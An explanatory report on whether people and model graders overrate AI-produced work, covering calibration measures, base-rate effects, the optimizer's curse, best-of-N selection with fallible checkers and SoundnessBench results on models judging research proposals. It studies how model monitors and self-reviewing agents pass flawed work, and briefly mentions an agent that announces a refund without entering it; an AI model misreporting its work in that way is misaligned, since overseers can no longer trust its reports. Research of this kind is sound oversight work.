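# Do evaluators overrate AI-produced work? Evidence on optimism in judging whether it will succeed

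## What it means to overrate a piece of AI work

A person or AI model judging whether work will succeed shows directional optimism when it wrongly predicts success more often than it wrongly predicts failure. Researchers studying how people and models judge AI output have reported this bias under several names, including optimism bias, overconfidence and agreeableness bias. Some have also found judges that are too harsh.

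*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent (a language model that carries out a task in many steps using tools) that had to fix an error in an authentication service. Before the agent wrote anything, a second copy of the same model put the chance of success at 72%. Partway through, the estimate was 78%. When the patch, the proposed change to the code, was ready, a reviewing copy gave it a 92% chance and called it "a correct and complete fix". Another reviewer, told to look for bugs, still gave it 85%. The patch then failed the hidden tests.

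The reviewing model here is a grader, meaning a person or model that judges whether a piece of work has succeeded or will succeed. A language model in this role is called a model grader, or "LLM judge". The outcome is the independent result used to check the grade, in this case the hidden tests. A single failure is weak evidence of overrating, since even a well-calibrated estimate of 92% should be wrong about one time in twelve. Detecting a consistent bias requires many grades and the base rate, which is the share of all the judged work that succeeds. In this experiment, GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of 100 tasks, while the copies of it that reviewed the work put the chance of success at 73% on average.

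Graders may judge AI work at different stages. They may see only a plan, such as a research proposal that nobody has carried out, and the outcome is what happens when somebody tries it. They may see finished code, or the record of an agent's run that ends with a statement that the job is done. Or they may see a research result, which consists of a claim that some method works and the experiments behind it, and the outcome is whether the claim holds up when others check it.

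Overrating AI work matters mainly because people can't check everything themselves, and in software they are falling behind. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They estimate that agents working alongside a developer raised lines of code by 741% and pull requests (bundles of changes submitted for review) by 65%, but releases by only 20%. They attribute the difference to human bottlenecks such as review. At Meta, changes per developer rose by 51% in a year and the typical change roughly doubled in size, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell (*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, 2026).

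The obvious remedy is to have models do the reviewing. In a survey of 377 engineers and managers, sponsored by a vendor of AI review, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that the same agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). It is unclear how much this helps. Murphy-Hill (2026, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found no link between using AI for review and having less difficulty keeping up. Research is moving in the same direction. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents can now generate hypotheses, run experiments and draft papers, so someone has to decide which ideas deserve the computing time.

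### Passed or rejected, succeeded or failed

Suppose a grader sees 40 patches, of which 10 work and 30 do not, and must pass or reject each one.

| | Patch succeeds | Patch fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes it | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Grader rejects it | 1 | 21 | 22 |
| Total | 10 | 30 | 40 |

The true-positive rate is the share of successful work that the grader passes, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of failing work that the grader passes, here 9 out of 30, or 30%. Precision is the share of passed work that is successful, here 9 out of 18, or 50%. Readers often confuse the false-positive rate with the share of passed work that is failing, which is 50% in this example and would be higher if successes were rarer.

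The grader in the table is right about 30 patches out of 40, an accuracy of 75%. A grader that rejected all 40 without reading them would have the same accuracy, even though all ten of its mistakes would be wrongful rejections and nine of the ten in the table are wrongful passes. Subtracting the percentage of patches that succeed from the percentage the grader passes shows the difference. The grader in the table passes 45% when 25% succeed, which is 20 points too many, while the one that rejects everything is 25 points too low.

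In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found this problem when they had 14 models judge AI-written feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Most of the models recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback, so their false-positive rates were above 75%. Their accuracy still looked respectable because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than a judge that approved everything, which would be right about 92.5% of the time.

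### Grades that come as probabilities

Many graders give a probability of success instead of a verdict. A grader is well calibrated if its probabilities match actual success rates, so that work it rates at 70% succeeds 70% of the time. The simplest check is to subtract the base rate (the share of work that actually succeeds) from the mean estimate. For GPT-5.2-Codex above, that is 73 minus 35, so its estimates were too optimistic by 38 percentage points on average.

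This check can miss errors because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Suppose a grader gives ten patches a 90% chance of success and five succeed, then gives ten others a 30% chance and seven succeed. Its mean estimate is 60%, and 12 of the 20 patches succeed, which is also 60%. The difference is zero, even though the grader's estimates were 40 points too high for the first group and 40 points too low for the second.

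Expected calibration error, or ECE, picks this up. The analyst sorts the estimates into bins, compares the average estimate in each bin with the share of that bin that succeeded, and averages the differences with their signs removed:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × | accₘ − confₘ |

Here nₘ is the number of items in bin m, N is the total number of items, accₘ is the share of the bin that succeeded, and confₘ is the bin's mean estimate. In the example, ECE is 0.40. The measure has known faults. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that its value depends on the number of bins and that a model that is always confident can score well when nearly everything succeeds.

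For measuring optimism, ECE's bigger fault is that it uses absolute values, which remove the direction of the errors. A model with an ECE of 5 points could be optimistic throughout, pessimistic throughout or neither, as Cho and Koshiyama (2026) note in *OptimismBench*. Removing the absolute values gives what *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) calls the "expected signed calibration error". But for estimates of success, the sum over bins equals the base rate minus the mean estimate. This is the simple check with its sign reversed, so upward and downward errors still cancel. It seems better to report them separately.

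*V-ECE* (2026) makes a roughly similar split, between overconfidence and underconfidence, but it defines overconfidence as too much certainty in whichever answer the model favours. If a grader gives patches a 10% chance of success and 30% of them succeed, it is overconfident by that definition, because it is too sure they will fail, but it is also too pessimistic. So a finding of "overconfidence" is evidence of optimism only where the researchers measured confidence in success.

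Cho and Koshiyama use their own signed measure, which doesn't require knowing the outcome. They ask a model for the probability that something succeeds and, separately, the probability that it fails. They add the two, subtract 100, and count a positive remainder as optimism. This tests whether the two answers are consistent, not whether they are too high. A model that gave every doomed project a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure would score zero. Their own example of a distorted judgment, a startup given 70% for success and 15% for failure, scores −15, which counts as pessimism even though a low probability of failure hardly looks pessimistic. Results on this measure are hard to compare with results from measures that check grades against outcomes.

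A grader can be perfectly calibrated and still lack discrimination, the ability to rank successful work above failing work. If a quarter of all patches succeed and the grader gives every patch a 25% chance, its calibration is perfect, but its estimates can't help anyone choose between patches. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two successes get estimates of 90% and 70%, and three failures get 80%, 60% and 50%. The success has the higher estimate in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. Subtracting 20 points from every estimate would leave AUROC unchanged, so it can't show whether the estimates are too high or too low overall.

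ECE has the opposite trouble. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, observes that it mixes a model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones with its general readiness to sound confident. For pass-or-reject grades, signal detection theory, a framework from the study of human perception, keeps the two apart:

d′ = z(true-positive rate) − z(false-positive rate)

c = −½ × [z(true-positive rate) + z(false-positive rate)]

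The function z turns a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, measures how far apart good and bad work look to the grader. The criterion, c, measures whether the grader leans towards passing or failing work. It is zero when the grader errs at the same rate on good and bad work, and negative when the grader leans towards passing. The grader in the table has a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about −0.4, so it distinguishes good work from bad fairly well but is somewhat lenient. Some researchers treat rejection as the positive answer, which reverses the sign of c and makes a "false alarm" the rejection of good work.

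### Firm outcomes and opinions

All of these measures take the outcome as given, and some outcomes deserve more trust than others.

The firm outcomes are those a computer can check. The authentication case comes from *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a set of software tasks. Each task has tests that show whether the patch fixed the issue and whether everything that worked before still works. *τ-bench* (2024) has a comparable check for agents that deal with customers. After the conversation, a program checks what the agent changed in the database and whether its replies contained the required figures, so an agent that announces a refund without entering it fails.

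Even firm outcomes, such as test results, can be wrong. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for 500 real software issues and evaluated Claude Opus 4.8 on them. About a quarter of the patches that passed every hidden test still behaved wrongly on some input. Tests can also fail good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some of these tasks have tests that require details the task description never mentioned, and others have tests that cover too little and let incomplete fixes through. Overly strict tests make graders look more optimistic than they are, while tests that cover too little make them look less optimistic than they are.

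Broken tests could probably explain only part of the gap in the opening case. If 30 of the 100 tasks had broken tests, and every one of those tests wrongly failed a good patch, the base rate for GPT-5.2-Codex would rise from 35% to 65%, still below the 73% that its reviewers expected.

Other outcomes are themselves human judgments, such as the feedback labels that experts gave in Jain and colleagues' experiment. For research plans, there is often no other outcome to use unless someone carries them out. Ho and colleagues took 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and labelled each by the average score reviewers had given the paper for soundness, leaving out papers with middling scores. They describe these labels as proxies because the reviewers had read the whole paper, including the results, while the model graders saw only the plan. To remove this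 mismatch, they had 12 researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. These judgments are still opinions, and most of the 327 proposals were judged by only one person.

*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) shows how noisy such opinions are. Four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written ones that the projects had already accepted. Without knowing which were which, they approved only 68% of the human patches. A grader that passed all 47 would seem to be wrong about a third of the time, though all of them had been merged. Even after an adjustment for this noise, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of their objections were to bugs and some to style, which the tests do not measure. When the outcome is an opinion, then, "optimistic" means more lenient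 than the reviewers who gave it.

### Three claims that sound alike

Graders may approve a lot of bad work because they lean towards approval, because they cannot tell good work from bad, or because most of the work is bad. People often confuse these explanations, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The graders in Jain and colleagues' experiment were heavily biased towards approving work, although more than nine-tenths of it was good. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found nearly the reverse, a bias towards rejecting work. Their five model graders checked restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements and always had the evidence of any error in view. They caught at least 99% of the planted errors. But as the account of the checks behind each recommendation grew more detailed, one grader went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations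 to 96%. The two most advanced models barely changed.

A grader that flips a coin has no lean and no discrimination. Over the 40 patches in the table, it would on average pass 5 that work and 15 that do not, so three-quarters of the patches it approved would be bad. Even a grader with good discrimination and no lean will pass more failures than it rejects successes if failures are more common. This is why raw scores from a fallible judge are too high when most answers are wrong and too low when most are right, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains.

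These problems need different remedies. Telling a grader to be stricter may correct a bias toward leniency, but it will not by itself help the grader see flaws it was missing, and neither change improves the work being graded. The base rate of success can also change quickly. OpenAI reports that the pass rate of leading models on the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A grader whose estimates averaged 73% throughout would have gone from about 50 points too optimistic to about 7 points too pessimistic.

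## Theory: how rare success turns ordinary grading errors into optimism

When most work fails, the raw pass rate is too high even if the grader passes bad work at the same rate as it fails good work. The size of the excess can be calculated from that error rate and the true success rate.

Suppose that of 1,000 research proposals, 50 would succeed if carried out and 950 would fail. A grader with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% would pass 40 of the proposals that would succeed and 190 of those that would fail, or 230 in all. Someone who trusted its verdicts would expect 23% of the proposals to succeed, but 5% would. Of the 230 it passed, only 17% would succeed.

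### Pass rates, precision and the base rate

Write b for the base rate, TPR for the true-positive rate and FPR for the false-positive rate. The pass rate adds together the good work and the bad work that the grader passes, and Bayes' rule gives precision as the good part of that total:

pass rate = TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b)

precision = TPR × b / pass rate

Subtracting b from the pass rate gives the error in the reported success rate:

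pass rate − b = FPR × (1 − b) − (1 − TPR) × b

This is the share of wrongful passes minus the share of wrongful rejections. In the example these are 19% and 1% of all proposals, so the grader reports 18 points too much success. The error is zero at one particular base rate, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives:

break-even base rate = FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR)

This grader's break-even point is 50%. If 950 of the 1,000 proposals were good, it would pass 760 good ones and 10 bad ones. It would then look pessimistic, reporting 77% success when the true rate was 95%.

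Bayes' rule is simpler when written in odds. The odds that a passed proposal is good are the odds before grading multiplied by TPR / FPR. At a 5% base rate, the odds before grading are 1 to 19, and this grader's ratio is 4, so a pass raises the odds to 4 to 19. For a passed proposal to have even a 50% chance of success, the ratio would have to be 19. A grader with a true-positive rate of 80% would reach that ratio only by passing no more than about 4% of the bad proposals.

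Model graders can be far from that. Ho and colleagues asked 12 models to judge research proposals. The models' average rates were 91.8% and 74.0% under a standard prompt, and 36.2% and 19.9% under a prompt that told them to reject anything not clearly strong. The table applies these rates to the same 1,000 proposals.

| Grader (TPR / FPR) | Good proposals passed, of 50 | Bad proposals passed, of 950 | Reported success | Precision |
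|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example grader (80% / 20%) | 40 | 190 | 23% | 17% |
| Models, standard prompt (91.8% / 74.0%) | 46 | 703 | 75% | 6% |
| Models, strict prompt (36.2% / 19.9%) | 18 | 189 | 21% | 9% |

Under the standard prompt, the models would pass about 749 proposals, and choosing among them would be hardly better than choosing at random. The strict prompt cuts that number to about 207, but it rejects 32 of the 50 good proposals and raises precision only to 9%.

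The strict prompt also shows that the raw pass rate is a poor measure of a grader's leniency. Models given that prompt reject 64% of the good work and pass 20% of the bad, so they lean heavily towards rejection. At these rates, they would pass about 29% of the proposals in Ho and colleagues' own collection, half the 58% that count as sound. But among the 1,000 proposals here, they would pass four times the true share.

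These calculations assume that a grader's error rates stay the same when the base rate changes, which may not be true. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that model graders' error rates varied with task difficulty, and that a model checking software patches was more lenient on easy issues. A pool in which 95% of proposals fail might also contain many hopeless ones that any grader would reject, which would bring the false-positive rate below 74%. But the rate would have to fall to about 5% for half of the passed proposals to be good.

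### Noise and the hard–easy effect

Psychologists have argued about a similar pattern in human confidence for decades. In a typical experiment, people choose between two answers to a general-knowledge question and say how sure they are, from 50% to 100%. They tend to be overconfident when they get fewer than about 75% of a set of questions right, and underconfident on easier sets. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) traces this pattern, called the hard–easy effect, to a 1977 paper by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff.

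Language models also overestimate their chance of success when it is low and underestimate it when it is high. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) told 11 models a person's sex and an age the person had already reached. The models guessed the person's age at death and gave the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. The researchers took the true probability from actuarial tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

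Overconfidence on hard tasks may come from random error rather than a special bias. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) reanalysed three studies and showed that the same data could yield overconfidence or underconfidence, depending on how they were analysed. They then reproduced both effects with a model in which people hold accurate judgments but report them with random error.

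Suppose that 100 patches each have a 90% chance of working and 900 each have a 10% chance. A grader reports the correct figure for most patches, but one time in five, regardless of which group the patch is in, it reports the other group's figure. Its average estimate is 31%, although only 18% of the patches work, and only 35% of the patches it rates at 90% work. If the group sizes were swapped, its average estimate would be 69% and the true rate 82%. The errors are not biased towards approval in either case, but they pull the average estimate towards the middle of the scale, which is too high when most work fails and too low when most work succeeds.

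The choice of questions can add to the effect. Juslin and colleagues compared 35 sets of questions drawn at random from a defined population, such as all large German cities, with 95 sets that were not guaranteed to be random. Average confidence was 73% for both, but people got 72% right on the random sets and 64% on the others, so they were overconfident by 1 point and 9 points respectively. Benchmarks for AI work probably resemble the second group, since their designers often look for tasks that current models fail. A grader whose estimates are accurate for a typical mix of tasks could look optimistic on such a benchmark just because the designers left out the easy ones.

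Random error doesn't explain all overconfidence, however. Budescu, Wallsten and Au (1997) developed a method for separating systematic bias from random error, and in a new study they found clear overconfidence beyond what random error alone would produce.

Juslin and colleagues proposed a demanding test of whether people are really biased. The bias should appear whatever the difficulty, including on questions that people mostly get right. They found no study with randomly drawn questions, more than 75% correct answers and significant overconfidence. The equivalent test for graders is to try them on a pool where most of the work succeeds. A grader that is equally likely to misjudge work that succeeds and work that fails will look pessimistic there. One that leans towards approval will keep looking optimistic until the base rate passes its break-even point. For the models Ho and colleagues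 tested, that point is 24% under the strict prompt and 90% under the standard prompt, so noise that pushes equally in both directions can't account for the errors under the standard prompt.

With pass-or-reject grades, the criterion c shows whether a grader leans toward passing or rejecting work, without needing a second pool. With probabilities, researchers can estimate the noise by asking a model the same question many times and measuring how much its answers vary. This misses any error the model repeats on every run, so it gives only a lower bound on the noise.

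A user of these grades might reasonably object to excusing the optimism as noise, because a grader that knew only 5% of proposals succeed could allow for its own errors. The example grader could give every proposal it favours a 17% chance and every other proposal about 1%, and its average estimate would be right. If its average estimate is 23% instead, it has ignored how often such work fails, and whoever funds the proposals loses the same amount of money whether or not this is called a bias.

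### The optimizer's curse

People also use grades to pick the most promising candidate from a group, which introduces another error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that estimate will tend to be too high, even if every estimate is right on average.

The proof is short. Let μ be an option's true value and V its estimate, and suppose that V equals μ on average for every option. Call the option with the highest estimate s, and the option with the highest true value t. Then:

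E[V(s)] ≥ E[V(t)] = μ(t) ≥ E[μ(s)]

The first step holds because s has the highest estimate, the second because the estimate for t is right on average, and the last because no option is worth more than t. So the average estimate of the chosen option is at least as high as its average true value, and strictly higher whenever noise can change the choice. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias from Jensen's inequality and relates it to overfitting, where a model performs better on the data used to fit it than on new data.

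The curse is strongest when the options are hard to tell apart. With three equally good options and noise of one standard deviation, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average shortfall is 0.54, and at three standard deviations apart it is 0.07. These numbers come from a 2007 correction by Smith and Winkler, who named the curse. Their original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error that a reader later found.

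The number of candidates can be much larger for AI work. Suppose the true quality of research ideas is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a grader's score adds independent noise with the same distribution. Scores then have a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring of 100 ideas scores about 1.41 × 2.51 = 3.5. Half of the variance in scores is noise, so an idea's expected quality is half its score, or about 1.8 for the top-scoring idea.

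| Ideas graded | Average score of the winner | Average true quality of the winner | Average quality of the best idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

Grading more ideas still helps, since the top-scoring idea of 1,000 is better than the top-scoring idea of 100. But the gap between its score and its quality also grows, from 1.1 to 2.3. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, attributes the problem to the estimate rather than the decision. Gelman's example is a decision tree in which someone picks the better-looking option at each branch and adds up the estimates. The total is too high even if each choice is the best available. A research plan with many such choices would have the same problem.

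Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which starts from a prior belief about how good such options usually are and moves each estimate towards it, moving noisier estimates further. In the example this means halving every score, which doesn't change the ranking. But the correction can change the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. An idea that scores 3.0 with a noise of 1 has an expected quality of 1.5. An idea that scores 3.5 with a noise of 2 has an expected quality of only 0.7, because just a fifth of the variation in such scores reflects quality. So a grader ought to discount a high score more for a vague sketch than for a detailed plan.

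In auctions, this problem is known as the winner's curse. The highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a 1969 sale of Alaskan oil leases in which the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million. It also notes that if bidders have different biases, the auction selects for bias as well as for bad luck. This seems important for AI work because if some proposals use a style that a grader overrates, the winner will tend to be one of them, and averaging many grades from the same grader won't remove the error.

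### Picking from many attempts with a fallible checker

AI developers often have a model attempt a task many times and submit an attempt that a checker accepts. The checker may be a set of tests or a model grader. Iyengar gives an exact formula for how well this works when the system picks at random among the accepted attempts, and counts as a failure any task where the checker accepts none:

success after N attempts = precision × [1 − (1 − pass rate)^N]

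The term in brackets is the chance that the checker accepts at least one attempt. It approaches 1 as N grows, so the success rate can never exceed the checker's precision.

Suppose that each attempt at a task has a 5% chance of being right, and that the checker, like the example grader, accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The chance of submitting a right answer is 4% with one attempt, 16% with ten, and at most 17% with any larger number. With 100 attempts, at least one is right 99% of the time, but the checker can't distinguish it from the roughly 19 wrong answers it also accepts.

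The loss can be large even with a fairly good checker. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model answered each question in a set of school mathematics problems 32 times and was right 20.9% of the time. A perfect checker raised this to 77.2%. Flipping 10% of the checker's verdicts at random lowered the figure to 53.1%, and flipping 30% lowered it to 28.7%. If every question had been equally hard, the formula would have given about 70% and 38%. The results were probably worse because the questions varied in difficulty, and precision drops sharply on those where right answers are rarest.

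For the same reason, extra attempts can do harm. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models write programs until one passed a limited set of tests, then tested that program more thoroughly. Tasks that need many attempts are mostly hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. When they penalized wrong submissions, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free.

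Stroebl and colleagues also found that passing programs from weaker models were more often wrong. Iyengar reports that wrong programs from stronger models pass more often (31% of them for GPT-4o, against 1.5% for the weaker Vicuna-7B). Both can be true because stronger models write fewer wrong programs to begin with. At those pass rates, if the weak model is right 10% of the time, the strong one is right 90% of the time, and all correct programs pass, then about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's.

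Some systems submit the attempt with the highest score instead of choosing at random among those accepted. Their success depends on the checker's precision at the very top of its scale, where the optimizer's curse is worst. Iyengar found that picking the top scorer worked well on one set of mathematics problems, with 86–93% success against about 81% for a method using model judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it reached about 43%, below the 46–49% from a single call to a judge. Training a model against a grader is also a form of selection, repeated over a great many attempts.

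### Correcting a measured pass rate

If a grader's error rates are known, one can work backwards from its pass rate to the true base rate. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening, and researchers now apply it to model graders:

estimated base rate = (pass rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the example grader, this gives (0.23 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.05, the true share of good proposals. In the pool where 95% of proposals were good, it gives (0.77 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.95. It works even for the very lenient models under the standard prompt, giving (0.749 − 0.740) / (0.918 − 0.740) ≈ 0.05.

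In practice, researchers have to estimate the error rates from a calibration set, a sample of work with both a grade and a known outcome. Small mistakes in these estimates can cause large errors in the estimated base rate. If researchers put the false-positive rate of the lenient models at 72% instead of 74%, the estimated base rate rises from 5% to 15%. If they put it at 76%, the estimate is −7%. The same two-point mistakes for the example grader would give 8% and 2%.

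The reason is the small denominator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the approximate variance of the estimate, where n is the number of graded items, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of successes and failures in the calibration set:

variance = [pass rate × (1 − pass rate) / n + (1 − b)² × FPR × (1 − FPR) / m₀ + b² × TPR × (1 − TPR) / m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

With 1,000 graded proposals and a calibration set of 100 successes and 100 failures, the standard error is about 7 points for the example grader and 25 points for the lenient models. The first is not much use for measuring a base rate of 5%, and the second is no use at all. Nearly all of the error comes from the term with m₀, so when success is rare it is better to spend most of the labelling effort on failures.

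This problem has already occurred in real evaluations. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected a model judge's verdicts on recommended titles. For a film catalogue, three of the four corrected rates fell below zero because one of the error rates was estimated from three labels. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge monitoring customer transactions flagged no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. The correction could not recover any of them because there were no flags to rescale. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) set negative estimates to zero, which avoids an impossible answer but adds no information.

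Using one correction for several models is riskier still. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that any mismatch in the error rates produces a bias proportional to 1 / (TPR − FPR). In one test on biology questions, a judge's TPR − FPR was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In one comparison from Fiedler's case study, a shared correction confidently ranked the worse model higher.

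Fiedler found that PPI++ works better with weak graders. Methods in this family start from the success rate in the calibration set and use the grader's verdicts only to adjust it. They therefore need a calibration set with about the same base rate as the work under study. If half of the calibration set were successes, the example grader would pass exactly half of it, so the simplest version of the method would make no correction and would leave the estimate for the 1,000 proposals at 23%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct estimate in this case, as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both sets.

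No method of this kind can identify which proposals are good. The correction shows that about 50 of the 1,000 proposals would succeed, but all 230 that passed received the same verdict, and each has a 17% chance of success. Another ten good proposals are among the 770 rejects. Telling the good proposals from the bad requires new information about each one.

A second grader might help if its mistakes were independent of the first's. With the same error rates, it would pass 32 of the 40 good proposals and 38 of the 190 bad ones among the 230 that the first grader passed, raising precision from 17% to 46%. But model graders often make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight model judges. Taking a majority vote over nine calls instead of one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%,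 and final success barely changed. On the GPQA science questions, nine calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and final success rose by between 1 and 5 points.

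## Experiments: models grading research proposals before they are carried out

Model graders approve most research proposals, including most of those that experts consider badly designed. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that compare model judgments with human ones. Few studies compare a model's forecast with the research's actual outcome.

### SoundnessBench

Ho and colleagues built their test set, SoundnessBench, from 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR between 2022 and 2026. ICLR reviewers score the soundness of a paper's methods separately from its novelty and presentation. The researchers kept only papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and agreed with one another. They counted a paper as sound if its average soundness score was 3 or more, and unsound if it was 2 or less.

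Gemini 2.5 Pro then turned each paper into a plan, keeping the original wording where possible and leaving out results and any claim that the method worked. Other models split each plan into single claims and looked for support in the paper, and the researchers dropped any plan that had less than 70% of its claims supported. That left 641 sound proposals and 458 unsound ones. One unsound proposal was to replace the usual functions inside a neural network with the absolute value function, in the hope of more "individualized" representations. All three of its experiments used MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits.

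The 12 models read the hypothesis and the planned experiments, wrote a justification, and answered "high" or "low". The standard prompt described a "low" proposal as one with a vague or trivial hypothesis, missing controls, weak metrics or fundamental flaws. The strict prompt kept the same task but told the models to answer "low" unless the evidence of rigour was clear and compelling.

The table covers eight of the models and includes sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) under the standard prompt, calculated from the published rates. A negative c means the model leans towards approval.

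| Model | Sound passed | Unsound passed | d′ | c | Sound passed, strict prompt | Unsound passed, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 99.4% | 98.0% | 0.5 | −2.3 | 76.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 94.5% | 0.7 | −1.9 | 25.0% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 71.8% | 1.3 | −1.2 | 66.4% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.1% | 74.0% | 1.1 | −1.2 | 35.9% | 10.9% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 84.6% | 86.2% | −0.1 | −1.1 | 47.0% | 49.7% |
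| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.8% | 62.8% | 1.3 | −1.0 | 18.8% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 76.6% | 49.3% | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.6% | 35.4% | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean of all 12 | 91.8% | 74.0% | | | 36.2% | 19.9% |

Under the standard prompt, nine of the 12 models passed more than 70% of the unsound proposals. In the whole collection, 58% of proposals are sound, but a model with the mean pass rates would pass about 84%.

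The models differed widely around this mean. GPT-5.4 had almost no lean toward approval, rejecting 25% of the sound proposals and passing 35% of the unsound ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones, but it passed twice as many of the unsound ones because its threshold for approval was much lower. Kimi-Linear passed unsound proposals a little more often than sound ones, so its approval was no evidence that a proposal was sound. Newer models have since replaced all 12, and because the 12 varied so much, their average is a poor guide to how any particular successor will behave.

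On average, the strict prompt replaced wrongful passes with wrongful rejections, but its effect depended heavily on the model. It removed nearly all of Claude Opus 4.6's lean toward passing proposals, but the model also became worse at telling flawed proposals from sound ones (its d′ fell from 1.3 to 1.0). GPT-5.4, which had little lean to begin with, rejected all 1,099 proposals. Anyone using such a prompt would therefore have to test it on labelled examples for each model.

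Some of the proposals that the models rejected under the strict prompt might have deserved rejection, if the conference reviewers had been too lenient. To check this, Ho and colleagues looked at the sound proposals whose papers the conference had selected for a talk or special mention. The models still rejected 61.3% of these on average, compared with 63.8% of all sound proposals.

### Experts who saw only the plan

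A more serious objection to the unsound labels is that disappointing results may have lowered the reviewers' scores. The models never saw those results, so they would then look optimistic even if they had judged the proposals correctly.

Twelve researchers read and labeled 327 of the plans without results. Under the standard prompt, the models' mean false-positive rate on these plans was 64.8% when measured against the researchers' labels and 65.3% when measured against the conference labels.

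The published rates imply that the researchers called about 86 of the 327 plans sound, while about 119 were sound according to the conference labels. The two sets of labels agree on about 260 plans, and the researchers were harsher on 50 of the other 67. If knowledge of bad results had driven the low scores, one would expect the opposite. On average, the models passed about 72% of the 327 plans, and the researchers passed 26%.

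But only one expert read each plan, so nobody knows how often two experts would agree, and an unusually strict group of experts would produce the same gap. GPT-5.4 was again nearly neutral, passing 27% of the plans that the researchers rejected and 70% of those they accepted.

### Model size, literature search and planted flaws

Larger models were no less lenient when Ho and colleagues compared models from the Qwen3.5 family with 2 billion to 122 billion parameters. The 35-billion model passed 92.8% of sound proposals and 80.8% of unsound ones, compared with 71.8% and 69.0% for the 2-billion model. By these figures, the 35-billion model was better at telling the two apart (d′ of about 0.6, compared with 0.1), but it also approved more of both kinds. The 122-billion model passed 73.4% of unsound proposals, still more than the smallest model.

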